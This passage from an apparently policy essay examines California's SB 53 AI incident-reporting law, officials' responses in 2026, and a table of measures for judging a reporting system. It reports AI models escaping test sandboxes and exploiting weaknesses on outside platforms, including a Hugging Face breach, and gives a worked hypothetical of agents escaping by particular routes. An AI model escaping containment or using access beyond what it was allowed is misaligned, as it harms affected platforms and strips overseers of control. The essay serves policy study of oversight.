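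Outsiders can't tell whether reporting reduces harm before the first public summary in January 2027, but the governor and legislators receive the incident reports, possibly with parts blacked out (CalMatters, 2025). At the August hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. A low count in January would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence of how safe the models were.

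California learned about the Hugging Face breach, but not because SB 53 required a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that didn't disclose it. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. Google and Meta later confirmed intrusions during tests.

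Officials then acted on the public disclosures. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI. On November 18 the state published recommendations that would expand incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. California therefore provides evidence that officials act when they have information about incidents, but almost no evidence yet that they got that information from mandatory reports.

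The Carnegie study published eight days earlier is more favorable to SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say it aims to produce evidence, so that lawmakers need not choose between acting too early and acting too late. They also regard how California sorts incident information as an early choice with long-lasting consequences. They know the system well, but not all of them are outsiders to it. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

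What the office does with a report may matter as much as the threshold. SB 53, in CounselStack's copy, requires it to review reports from developers and allows it to review reports from the public, but a review may not lead to action. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with little authority, society bears most of the burden and gets little of the benefit. The office's record with disasters is not encouraging. A state audit covered by LAist found that it had never completed its reports on the lessons of disasters on time. The auditors argued that prompt reports on the 2017 wildfires might have led Butte County, where the Camp Fire struck the following year, to improve its preparations.

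### How to judge a system

A reporting system needs measures of success other than the number of reports. The four signs in the table are closer to what a regulator wants, but a company or an agency could manipulate each of them.

| Sign | How to measure it | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events first learned from reports | Share of known serious events that the agency heard about from a report before the press | Add trivial events to the total, or file just before a news story appears | Let outside researchers compile the list of serious events |
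| Time to action | Days from the first notice to a warning, repair or order | Count an acknowledgment as action, or finish the easy cases first | Publish the slowest cases and those still open |
| Changes made | Repairs and new safeguards that followed from reports | Count changes that the company had already planned | Compare dates, and test whether the change works |
| Gaps closed | Kinds of unclaimed event that now have a responsible authority | Name an authority but give it no staff, or stop recording unclaimed reports | Follow the next report of that kind to its end |

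An agency's median time to action may not reflect the cases that matter most. If the agency deals with nine reports in two days each and a tenth in 300 days, its median is two days, even if the tenth report concerns a dangerous fault that goes uncorrected for most of a year. General Motors' faulty ignition switch would have been one of these slow cases.

Before crediting a change to reporting, an agency would need to show that a report, or a warning based on one, had altered somebody's decision. Less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says it did so because the model had reached one of the company's own safety thresholds, so the timing alone would not show that reporting led to the pause.

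None of the four signs measures harm, but an agency could sometimes estimate its effect on harm by comparing incidents with different causes. Suppose it warns developers that agents are escaping through a particular software service. In the six months before the warning, agents escaped 12 times by that route and 10 times by others. In the six months after, they escaped 3 times by that route and 11 times by others. Growth in testing or a change in reporting habits would probably have affected the counts for all routes, so the drop from 12 to 3 is fairly good evidence that the warning worked. The agency would have to name the routes before seeing the later counts, so that it couldn't pick whichever one had improved. It would also need to check that developers had not relabeled the escapes.
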